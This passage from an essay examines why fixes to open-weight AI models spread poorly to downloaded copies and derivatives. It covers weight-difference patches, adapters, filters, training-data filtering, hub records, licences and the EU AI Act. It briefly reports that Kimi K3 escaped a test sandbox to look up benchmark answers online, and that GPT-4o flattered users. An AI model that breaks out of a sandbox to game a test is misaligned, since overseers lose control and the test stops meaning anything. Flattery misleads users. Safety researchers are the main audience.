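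The files that come with the weights can also have flaws. A chat template is a short script that arranges a conversation in the form the model saw during training. llama-cpp-python, a library for running models on ordinary computers, did not restrict what the template in a model file could do, so a malicious file could run commands on the computer that loaded it (CVE-2024-34359). The library's maintainers added restrictions in version 0.2.72. A model's publisher can also correct a bad template without changing the weights.

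If the flaw is in the weights, somebody has to change how the model itself behaves. Han and Takahashi (2026) tested eight public versions of Meta's small model Llama-3.2-1B in *Safety Direction Adapter*. On a 100-point scale of resistance to harmful requests, one fine-tuned version scored 14 points lower than Meta's own instruction-trained version. The maker of the fine-tuned version could retrain it, and so could anyone else with the weights, suitable data and hardware.

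Finally, the flaw can be in the system around the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a test sandbox, a closed environment, to find a benchmark's answers online. A tester can close the gap in the sandbox without changing the model. But the model will still tend to look for a way out, so the next operator with a sandbox that has a gap will have the same problem.

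### Why weights are harder to patch than code

A language model calculates each answer from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, so a flaw in its behaviour isn't contained in a single line of code. Researchers can sometimes find parts of the network that contribute to a behaviour, but those parts usually contribute to others too.

A repair can therefore change behaviour that nobody meant to change. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it refuse harmless ones.

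Developers also can't confirm a repair by reading the model's weights, so they have to test the model on a sample of prompts. Suppose a corrected model passes all 3,000 prompts in a random sample of what users ask. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing all 3,000. At that failure rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would give about 1,000 bad answers a day. Attackers can do more damage because they search for the prompts that still fail.

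Even scoring the answers is uncertain. Han and Takahashi used three AI models as judges and took the majority verdict. All three agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 answers, and relying on a single judge could turn a measured improvement in safety into a decline.

### Four forms of repair

The most thorough repair is a new checkpoint, a complete set of corrected weights. The developer can retrain the model as much as necessary and test the result as a whole. But anyone who has made a derivative then has to repeat their own training on the new version or stay on the old one. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ReLoRA* that a company with 2,000 customised versions would need about 8,000 hours of processor time for every update, at four hours per version.

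An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a user loads alongside the model. *Heirloom* (2026) describes one with 17.4 million parameters for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion. The adapter is 35 MB, about a hundredth of the model's size at the same precision.

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller patch. It is a prefix, a block of numbers equivalent to 50 tokens (the units in which a model processes text), which the software inserts before every prompt. The prefix is trained to steer the model towards the answers a safer model would give. It adds only 0.003% to Llama-2-7B's parameter count. In tests of toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests, such prefixes improved safety about as much as adapters some 200 times their size. Arif and colleagues suggest that developers distribute them between major releases.

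Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter, a separate program that blocks certain prompts or answers. A filter works with any derivative, and its developer can update it in an afternoon. However, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the filter off.

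The fourth option is to publish a weight difference, which lists how much each weight has to change. People who maintain derivative models could then apply those changes without repeating their own training. This is the closest equivalent to a software patch, and it would be very useful if it worked reliably.

### Adding a correction to someone else's model

Let *W* be the weights of the original model. Someone fine-tunes it, which changes the weights by *T*, so the derivative is *W* + *T*. The developer later finds a flaw, trains a corrected model *W* + *D* and publishes the difference *D*. The derivative's owner adds it:

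(*W* + *T*) + *D* = (*W* + *D*) + *T*.

Patching the derivative therefore gives the same model as moving the fine-tuning to the corrected original. The owner doesn't need the training data behind either change.

The first requirement for the addition is that the weights correspond one to one, which they no longer do if the developer has moved to a new design. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, while Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers, mostly of a different type, and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. *Heirloom* explains that an adapter made for the old model has nowhere to attach on the new one.

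It also assumes that *D* has the same effect on the derivative as on the original. This can fail when *D* and *T* change the same weight in opposite directions. If fine-tuning lowered a weight by 0.3 and the correction raises it by 0.3, the weight returns to its original value and both changes are lost.

*D* and *T* can interfere even if they change different weights, because each layer works on the output of the one before. Suppose a model has two layers, which multiply their input first by a matrix *A* and then by a matrix *B*. Fine-tuning changes *A* to *A* + *T*, and the correction changes *B* to *B* + *D*. Together the layers now compute

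(*B* + *D*)(*A* + *T*) = *BA* + *BT* + *DA* + *DT*.

*BT* is the effect of the fine-tuning alone, and *DA* is the effect of the correction alone. *DT* appears only when someone combines the two changes, so neither the developer nor the derivative's maker has tested it. It is small if both changes are small, and it grows as the derivative moves further from the original. Real models have many more layers, with non-linear steps between them, so they have many more of these combined effects.

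Compressed copies store each weight in coarse steps, so if the owner adds *D* and rounds again, any change smaller than half a step disappears. The owner instead has to patch the uncompressed derivative, if they still have it, and then compress it again.

### Experiments with moving updates

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025), Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues tested this kind of addition on two releases of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on Turkish, calculated the resulting change in its weights and added that change to Llama 3.1. On a test of general knowledge in Turkish, the result scored 43.2%, the same as the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, compared with 27.7% for Llama 3.1 alone. The same method raised the score in Malagasy from 27.6% to 32.3% but slightly lowered it in Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 alone already scored higher than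 the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

The experiment shows that the Turkish training (*T*) can survive the addition of Meta's changes between the two releases (*D*). For a safety correction, it matters more whether *D* survives *T*, and a test of Turkish knowledge cannot measure that.

Lin and colleagues also found cases where the addition did great damage. They took five snapshots of the model OLMo 2 at different points in its training, fine-tuned each on mathematics problems and transferred the resulting weight differences from one snapshot to another. The last two snapshots came from a later stage of training that used more specialised data. The final snapshot solved 65.5% of a set of school mathematics problems before anything was added. Adding the difference from the fourth snapshot raised this to 77.1%, slightly more than fine-tuning the final snapshot directly, but adding the difference from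 the second lowered it to 17.3%. All five snapshots had the same architecture, so an owner could have added the wrong difference and made the model much worse without seeing an error message.

Xu and colleagues found that the strength of each change matters too. They trained Llama 3.1 further to imitate an update by its developer, and combined that update with an existing adapter for sorting newsgroup posts by topic. The combined model sorted 35.6% of posts correctly with both at full strength, and 77.2% with the update at 0.6 times its full strength and the adapter at 1.9 times. On a general-knowledge test, the score rose from 52.4% to 73.4% with the update at 0.3 times and the adapter at 1.8 times.

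In both cases the best setting weakened the developer's update. If that update had been a safety correction, the derivative's owner would have got the best performance on their own task by applying it at only 60% strength in the first case and 30% in the second.

Researchers are also trying to move updates between models whose weights do not correspond. In *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) do this for models of different widths by reproducing the update's effect on the model's internal calculations rather than its changes to individual weights. But according to *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026), such methods generally require calibration data or a known correspondence between the models. Someone therefore has to do extra work for each pair of models.

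### One safety patch for many derivatives

Han and Takahashi came closest to what a developer would face in an emergency. They made one safety correction from an original model and added it to public derivatives whose makers were not involved.

They first ran harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and recorded the numbers passing between its layers. For each layer, they subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction *v* that roughly separates the two kinds of prompt. The correction for a layer with weights *W* is

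*D* = *λv*(*v*ᵀ*W*).

In the original model, this strengthens the part of the layer's output along *v* by a fraction *λ*, which was 20% for the smallest models. Calculating it took a minute or two on one graphics processor and required no training.

Across the eight Llama models, the average score for resisting harmful requests rose from 50.9 to 59.3, above the 55.8 of Meta's own instruction-following version. Han and Takahashi also tried two earlier methods on the same models. SafetyLock adjusts the model's internal calculations while it runs, and RESTA adds a much larger weight difference. The table gives the average change in points, and a plus sign always means an improvement.

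| Patch | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting requests for cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Han and Takahashi's patch | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

All three patches made the models safer on average, but SafetyLock also made them refuse many harmless requests, which a developer who measured only safety would have missed. The results also varied between derivatives. Han and Takahashi's patch made three of the eight models worse overall. One of them, Vikhr-Instruct, lost 1.8 points, but gained 0.5 when the researchers recalculated *v* with a different set of harmless prompts. On four derivatives of the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, resistance to harmful requests improved by 5.6 points, but willingness to answer harmless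 ones fell by 7.6.

These results probably overstate how well the patch works, because the test prompts came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to derive *v*, and nobody tried to adapt an attack to the patched models. Still, they suggest that a shared correction could work as a stopgap for close derivatives if someone tests each one afterwards. A developer could not responsibly apply it to thousands of models without those tests.

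Publishing the patch is also risky, since people can use the same information to weaken refusals. Han and Takahashi therefore recommend a staged release with a review for misuse. Bitcoin's developers had a similar problem with patches that revealed a flaw, but the danger to each node ended once its owner upgraded. A safety direction could remain useful to attackers as long as copies of the model exist.

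### The update OpenAI withdrew and the models it could not

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI did not need to know which weights were responsible, because it still had the earlier version. Users got that version back without installing anything.

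That August, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around their refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. To test what an attacker could do, the company fine-tuned the larger model before the release to be as capable as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. It concluded that the result stayed below OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability.

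By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have withdrawn those copies if it had then found a flaw like GPT-4o's in the model.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards on purpose. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models for this purpose. Developers have tried to suppress dangerous knowledge through further training, called "unlearning", but Bengio and colleagues note that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it.

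Whether people install a correction therefore depends partly on whom the flaw harms. A company whose chatbot gives its customers bad advice has good reason to install one, much as a Bitcoin exchange wants to reject counterfeit coins. Someone who uses a model to cause harm wants to keep the flaw, and a correction published after release will do little to stop them. Developers have a better chance of preventing harm from dangerous abilities before they publish the weights.

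### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers can make dangerous knowledge harder to extract from a model by removing it from the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They aimed to keep certain knowledge of biology out of the models, and they tested for that knowledge with a public set of questions designed as a harmless stand-in for information about biological weapons.

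Their filter first searched every document for terms from a list. If a document contained at least two, the researchers used a small AI model, trained on examples labelled by experts, to determine whether to remove it. About 92% of documents didn't need this slower second step. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the main model. A stricter version skipped the second step and removed every document that the first had flagged, 8.4% of the main training data.

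The filtered models did much worse on the biology questions but no worse on unrelated tests. They also showed substantial resistance to relearning the knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, in 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion the researchers trained each model on. An attacker with enough suitable text and computing power could fine-tune a model on more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard helped against this, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied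 the information.

Filtering takes little computation, but it has drawbacks. The stricter filter removed many harmless documents, which could make the model less useful to a biologist even if general test scores don't fall. Developers also have to decide what is dangerous before training begins. If they later discover that the filter missed something, they may have to retrain the model from the start, and they can do nothing about copies of earlier models.

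Filtering training data also works better for some flaws than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing the data for a whole scientific field can give lasting protection, but that filtering does not give similar protection against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language. It would probably not have prevented GPT-4o's sycophancy either, since a model can learn to flatter people from ordinary conversation. They also cite a study in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, so the method's details seem to matter.

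Hacking is an especially difficult case because attacking software takes many of the same skills as defending it. Moonshot still tried filtering for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3 that it announced in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which cites Reuters, the company removed hacking material from the training text and the model's trial-and-error exercises. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering.

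The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model could still do the other 81%. One likely reason is that Moonshot, unlike O'Brien and colleagues, did not start from scratch. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers from the model's size that it has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. The 81% score is for the model as Moonshot released it, and users may be able to raise it with further training.

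Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing weights that extended the hacking abilities of open models. It reported that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. Filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that figure to below it, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, which solved 33.3%.

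## Whether a fix reaches the copies of a model

A Bitcoin node operator knows which program to update and where to find new versions. But many people who run an open-weight model got it from someone other than its developer, often under another name and in another file format. If the developer uploads a corrected version, those people may never hear about it.

### Hubs, hosts, libraries and private copies

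Most open-weight models spread through hubs, websites that store models for anyone to download. The largest, Hugging Face, had 2.96 million public model repositories by August 2026, according to *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), a summary of the company's own analysis. A repository holds a model's files, its description and a record of changes. Once a developer replaces the files with corrected ones, people who download the latest version get the fix.

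Others download models from intermediaries such as lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, which convert them into formats that run faster or on smaller machines. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that these three groups together had more than 22% of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025. The groups' users get a correction only after the group has converted the corrected model and uploaded it, much as Dogecoin's users had to wait for Dogecoin's maintainers to adopt Bitcoin's patches.

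Hosting companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access. A host can install a correction for all its customers at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o. But customers can often choose between a general model name, which the host may point to a newer version, and an exact version that never changes. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) advises programmers always to name the exact version, because otherwise their product can start behaving differently even though nobody has changed its code. This helps reliability, but a customer who follows the advice has to notice a correction and switch to it. Hubs and Ollama, a program for running models locally, offer the same choice.

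If the flaw is in the code that loads or runs a model, the fix comes in a new version of a software library. Version 3.9.0 of Keras, a popular library for building models, included critical security patches. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that, after this release, versions from 2023 still had many more downloads than most newer ones. The researchers did not consider this proof of slow upgrading, since download counts don't show who is using a version or why.

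Finally, some copies are kept privately on companies' servers, laptops and offline machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that no information flows back from these copies to the developer.

Even someone who checks the official sources can miss a correction. Developers often keep a model's code on GitHub and its weights on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream* (2025) found cases where updates reached one site much earlier than the other. A repository may also contain the same weights in two file formats. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) warns that if the developer updates only one of them, some users will still download the old weights.

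### How concentrated downloads are

If a few models account for most use, a hub could protect most users by contacting a few publishers. Downloads are concentrated. By August 2026, 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, examined the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026 and found that the top 100 had 53.4% of the group's downloads.

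Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, report that 2,875 models have 49.6% of all downloads. They selected these models by taking the 200 most downloaded in each of 265 weeks. Hugging Face (2026) gives exactly the same percentage for the top 200 models, which is probably a mistake. A hub that wanted to cover half of all downloads might therefore have to reach the publishers of a few thousand models, which is still manageable.

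Downloads are a poor measure of use, though. A company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while an automated test may download the same model every day. vLLM's tests, for example, load OPT-125M, a small model that few people use for anything else. To reduce this distortion, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download of a model per user per day, and for many of their results they counted only models less than a year old. The age limit makes sense for measuring popularity, but it leaves out old models that people still use, and a correction is most likely to miss copies of those models.

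### Which models come from which

To warn everyone whose model inherited a flaw, a developer needs to know which models descend from the flawed one. Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parent in a tag. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these tags to map 1.86 million models into family trees. One of IBM's Granite 3.1 models had 146 known descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were compressed copies, and only two had descendants of their own.

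Nobody knows how complete these trees are, because a derivative that names no parent looks like an original. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) could confirm 1.03 million parent–child links among 2.14 million repositories in October 2025. At most 48% of the repositories therefore had a confirmed parent, and fewer if any had more than one. The count depends on which records researchers accept. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used a dataset from three months earlier with fewer models but 3.02 million recorded links.

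Other records have gaps too. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) combined several parts of each repository's description because no single field reliably named the parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that only 49.2% of the models it covered had a tag for the type of task they performed, and it tries to fill such gaps by comparing the models themselves. This comparison could reveal a public derivative whose maker forgot to name its parent. A maker who wanted to hide the parent could probably defeat it with some effort, and nobody else can examine a model that its owner keeps private.

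Xu and colleagues also measured how well information survives when each publisher is supposed to pass it on. They started with 1,916 models whose licences restricted harmful uses and followed about 134,000 descendants. The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 59% would display it after one step, 20% after three and 2.5% after seven. One could tell from public records which restrictions applied for 38% of models after one step and 9% after seven, although the share rose and fell in between.

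A warning about a flaw would depend on the same chain of publishers, so it might also be lost along the way. Publishers could pass it on further than a licence restriction if they thought it would help their own users, but it would start later, after many of them had stopped maintaining their models. Ordinary software does better because a program usually lists the packages it needs in a form that other programs can read. Xu and colleagues traced strict software licences through Python packages and found some early weakening but no comparable collapse.

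Hugging Face could improve the records by changing its rules. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, letting models inherit missing licence information from their parents helped only if the hub enforced the rule almost everywhere, because the model at the top of many family trees had none to pass on. Requiring publishers to declare the licence information helped even with moderate enforcement. A rule that made every publisher name a model's parent or declare the model an original would probably do more to help warnings reach copies than a better way of sending them.

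### How often users change models

The 40-week median for Bitcoin nodes has no known counterpart for AI models. The nearest measurement is in *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026), which compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 open-source programs that used open models. The set of models changed in 14.4% of the pairs, while the set of software libraries changed in 38.1%.

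Developers rarely replaced one model with another. Of 1,426 model changes, 89% added a model, 8% removed one and 3% replaced one. By contrast, 39% of library changes were updates to a newer version. Developers gave a reason for 328 of the model changes, and cited poor or inconsistent output in only four.

These figures suggest that a correction published under a new name would spread slowly, since each program's developers would have to edit their code to use it. Banyongrakkul and colleagues could not detect corrections published under the old name. A program that always loads the latest files would receive such a correction without any change to its code. Model developers who want a fix to spread therefore have good reason to keep the name, even though the change may surprise users whose products depend on the old behaviour.

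### Reporting a flaw and warning users

CVE numbers work for flaws in software such as vLLM or Keras, because scanning tools can look for the affected versions. They work less well for flaws in a model's behaviour. The same flaw may affect models from several developers and all their derivatives, and nobody can find every affected copy by version number.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a way to handle such cases. Researchers would file standard reports, developers would promise not to sue people who test in good faith, and a shared system would pass each report to everyone it might affect. This system would be particularly useful for open-weight models, because people who make derivatives would otherwise depend on the original developer to warn them. It would still reach only those who had registered or were paying attention.

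The security company Protect AI runs a database of flagged models called Insights DB, and Hugging Face displays its findings. The database covers three dangers: files that can run malicious code when loaded, hidden changes to a model's design, and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of the 16,977 models that Insights DB had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22.1%, in 5,040 projects. People had also fine-tuned flagged models into 419 further models and used them in 1,239 online applications on Hugging Face.

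One small flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had been downloaded more than 655,000 times and appeared in 449 projects. Its weights were in a format that can contain executable code, and the database carried a warning that the file might run such code. Another 24 models had been fine-tuned from it. Four had been switched to Safetensors, a format designed to store weights without executable code. The other 20 had kept the old format, and most had never been scanned.

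Nguyen and colleagues also analysed 1,156 program files that used flagged models. They found no recurring pattern of programmers checking where a model came from or whether it was safe. Some had switched on an option that lets a model's repository run its own code.

The study is good evidence that a warning on a model's page does not by itself remove the model from other people's programs. It does not show that all these programmers ignored a warning, since some may have chosen the model before the database flagged it. A flag also does not prove that a model is dangerous. The flagged model with the most mentions was a tiny one that Hugging Face uses for testing. But the search also missed private code and renamed copies.

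The page is also an unreliable place for a warning. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a model card, the document that describes a model's uses and limits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, an analysis of 500 cards, concludes that they often leave out the particular risks of open weights. And a program that loads the model automatically doesn't show the card to anyone.

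Reports of flaws are most useful before the weights are public, while the developer can still correct every copy. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI let selected security partners test its model GLM-5.3 and then offered access through its own servers. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which Z.AI wrote with the research organisation Concordia AI, recommends this kind of staged release.

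### Takedowns, licences and the EU AI Act

A hub can delete a repository, which stops new downloads from that address but leaves existing copies intact. Anyone who has a copy can upload it again. Deciding when to delete a repository is also hard. Gorwa and Veale (2023) explain in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that a model can both contain objectionable content and serve as a tool with many lawful uses, so a hub can't judge it as it would a picture or a video.

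The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, shows how long an old model can circulate. Two new repositories for it together accounted for 3.5% of downloads of all models created in the year to August 2025. One of them had "archive" in its name, but Longpre and colleagues do not explain why people created them. The original licence, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model", and much newer versions were available when the new repositories were created. To enforce that term, someone has to find the people who ignore it and take them to court.

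Licence terms can also fail to reach the user. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* cites an audit by Jewitt and colleagues, which found that the required credit to a model reached the finished application in only 5.75% of cases.

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in the European Union. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) explains that the Act exempts models with free and open-source licences from most of these duties, unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. De Gregorio argues that the exemption is unclear. Most open-weight models do not qualify if "open-source" requires published training data, but some risky models could escape scrutiny if published weights are enough.

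Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the Code notes that open weights are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about risks.

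Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Few compressed copies or small fine-tunes would meet that test. A company that keeps using an old version hasn't modified anything, so this rule doesn't require it to install a correction.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The developer of an open-weight model could delete its repository and publish a notice, but could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

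| Mechanism | What it can do | Effect on a copy already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw report | Tell developers what to correct | None until the copy's owner hears of the flaw and acts |
| Vulnerability database | Warn people and mark dangerous files | A company's scanner can block the file if the company uses one |
| Hub takedown | Stop new downloads from one address | None |
| Licence | Require an upgrade or forbid certain uses | A court could enforce it against an owner who can be identified |
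| EU AI Act | Require testing, reports and warnings, and ask a provider for a recall | No technical effect; most owners have no duty as the model's provider |

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models share legal responsibility for foreseeable harm, following the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software. This could give hosts and software companies a reason to replace a flawed model, but it would have little effect on a person running a private copy.

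### When is it worth upgrading?

Blockchain users and model users have different reasons to install a fix. The comparison below is the author's own simplification, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a hard fork splits a network that is worth *V* to each user when everyone is on it. Each side of the split is worth *V* multiplied by its share of the users. If a share *x* has upgraded and upgrading costs *c*, an upgraded user gets *xV* − *c* and a user who stays behind gets (1 − *x*)*V*. Upgrading pays when

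*xV* − *c* > (1 − *x*)*V*, or *x* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*V*).

If *V* = 100 and *c* = 4, *x* must exceed 52%. Below that, each user does better to wait, even if all of them would be better off on the corrected chain. Above it, each upgrade gives the remaining users a stronger reason to follow. But people also act on what they expect others to do, so a deadline or a large pool's announcement can prompt users to upgrade while *x* is still low.

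The owner of a model doesn't need to match anyone else's copy. Upgrading is worthwhile when the owner's private benefit from the correction exceeds the expense and effort of upgrading, whether 1% or 99% of other owners have upgraded. A correction therefore doesn't need a majority to keep spreading, and reaching one gives the remaining owners no further reason to upgrade.

The result depends on whom the flaw hurts. The table again assumes that an upgrade costs 4.

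| Example of a flaw | Owner's benefit from the correction | Other people's benefit | Does the owner upgrade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot quotes prices that are too low | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Strangers can use the shop's chatbot to write scam emails | 1 | 50 | No |
| A model helps its owner break into computers | −20 | 50 | No, even if upgrading is free |

The wrong prices hurt the shop that runs the chatbot, so it has good reason to install the correction. Similarly, a blockchain node with an ordinary crash bug follows the same chain as everyone else, and its owner upgrades mainly to keep it running. But owners can't consider benefits they don't know about, and many Bitcoin nodes may have run for more than a year without a fix whose purpose was disguised. Many owners of derivative models would be just as uninformed, in their case because nobody could find them to tell them about a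 fix.

Whether users apply a fix also depends on how much work it takes. A shop that uses an unmodified model through a host may not need to do anything. A company with many customised versions would have to correct and test each one. The more a user has customised a model, the greater the benefit of a fix has to be before they apply it.

In the scam email example, upgrading would cost the shop 4 and bring it a benefit of 1, although the correction is worth 51 to everyone in total. If the shop expected to pay an average of 5 in damages for not upgrading, its benefit would rise to 6 and it would upgrade. This is the best argument for liability, and it applies to businesses that a victim can identify and sue. Public criticism or a customer's contract could have the same effect.

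Making the upgrade free or automatic won't help with the model used for break-ins, because its owner can refuse or reverse the upgrade. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

Blockchains handle this kind of user much better. After Bitcoin's miners and exchanges had installed the fix for the 2018 inflation flaw, a thief could have kept the old client and created coins, but the corrected nodes would have rejected them. But an open-weight model that helps with break-ins remains just as useful to its owner after everyone else has corrected their copies, unless the people it targets have improved their defences.

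### Could fixes to models spread faster?

Models still have some advantages over blockchains. Their users don't have to agree on a change, so anyone can repair a copy immediately. No group can delay a repair for everyone else in the way that miners delayed SegWit. People other than the developer can also write the repair, as Han and Takahashi did.

People who are free to adopt a fix may not do so. The makers of the sentiment model's 24 children could each have moved to the safer file format without asking anyone, but only four did. Hugging Face made a tool that converts a model's files to this format and sends the result to the model's owner for approval, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* found that developers were not accepting these proposals. They would probably be more reluctant to accept a correction to the weights, which needs testing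 because, unlike the conversion, it changes the model's behaviour.

Concentrated hosting is a better reason for optimism, particularly for the largest models. Most people cannot run these at home and have to rely on a host or a large organisation. A developer could plausibly telephone all the main hosts in a day, as Bitcoin's developers telephoned mining pools. It is much harder to get a fix to every copy of a small model, which can run on a laptop. According to Longpre and colleagues, the average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters, but the median had only 406 million, because a few very large models raise the average.

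It is hard to say how much open-model use goes through hosts. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts, but those figures cover only the ten most used open models each month. Longpre and colleagues did not rely on OpenRouter because its models and customers are not typical. Hosts also cannot control what people do after leaving them. If the main hosts removed a model's ability to help with hacking, customers who wanted that ability would have a reason to rent servers and run the old weights themselves.

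New models may also replace flawed ones before anyone needs to correct them. Tastes in new models change quickly. Google, Meta and OpenAI once had 40% to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face, but their share was marginal by 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families, had 14% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

But people who download a new model don't necessarily stop using the old one. The most downloaded model in Friedman's snapshot of July 2026 was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which came out in 2021 and helps programs search for texts with similar meanings. It had 255 million downloads, or 9.1% of the total for the 3,000 models. Automated software may account for many of these downloads, but the model's flaws still matter if a program loads it and uses the result. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found a similar pattern inside individual programs. Among projects whose number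 of models grew, the typical one doubled its number, and 41% had never removed or replaced any. The model developers added most often was a version of BERT, which Google released in 2018.

Replacement probably works better for chatbots, whose users notice when a newer model gives better answers, than for small models that do one job inside a larger program. The new version may also inherit the flaw, because developers often train it from the same base as the old one, as Moonshot appears to have done with Kimi K3.1 Pro.
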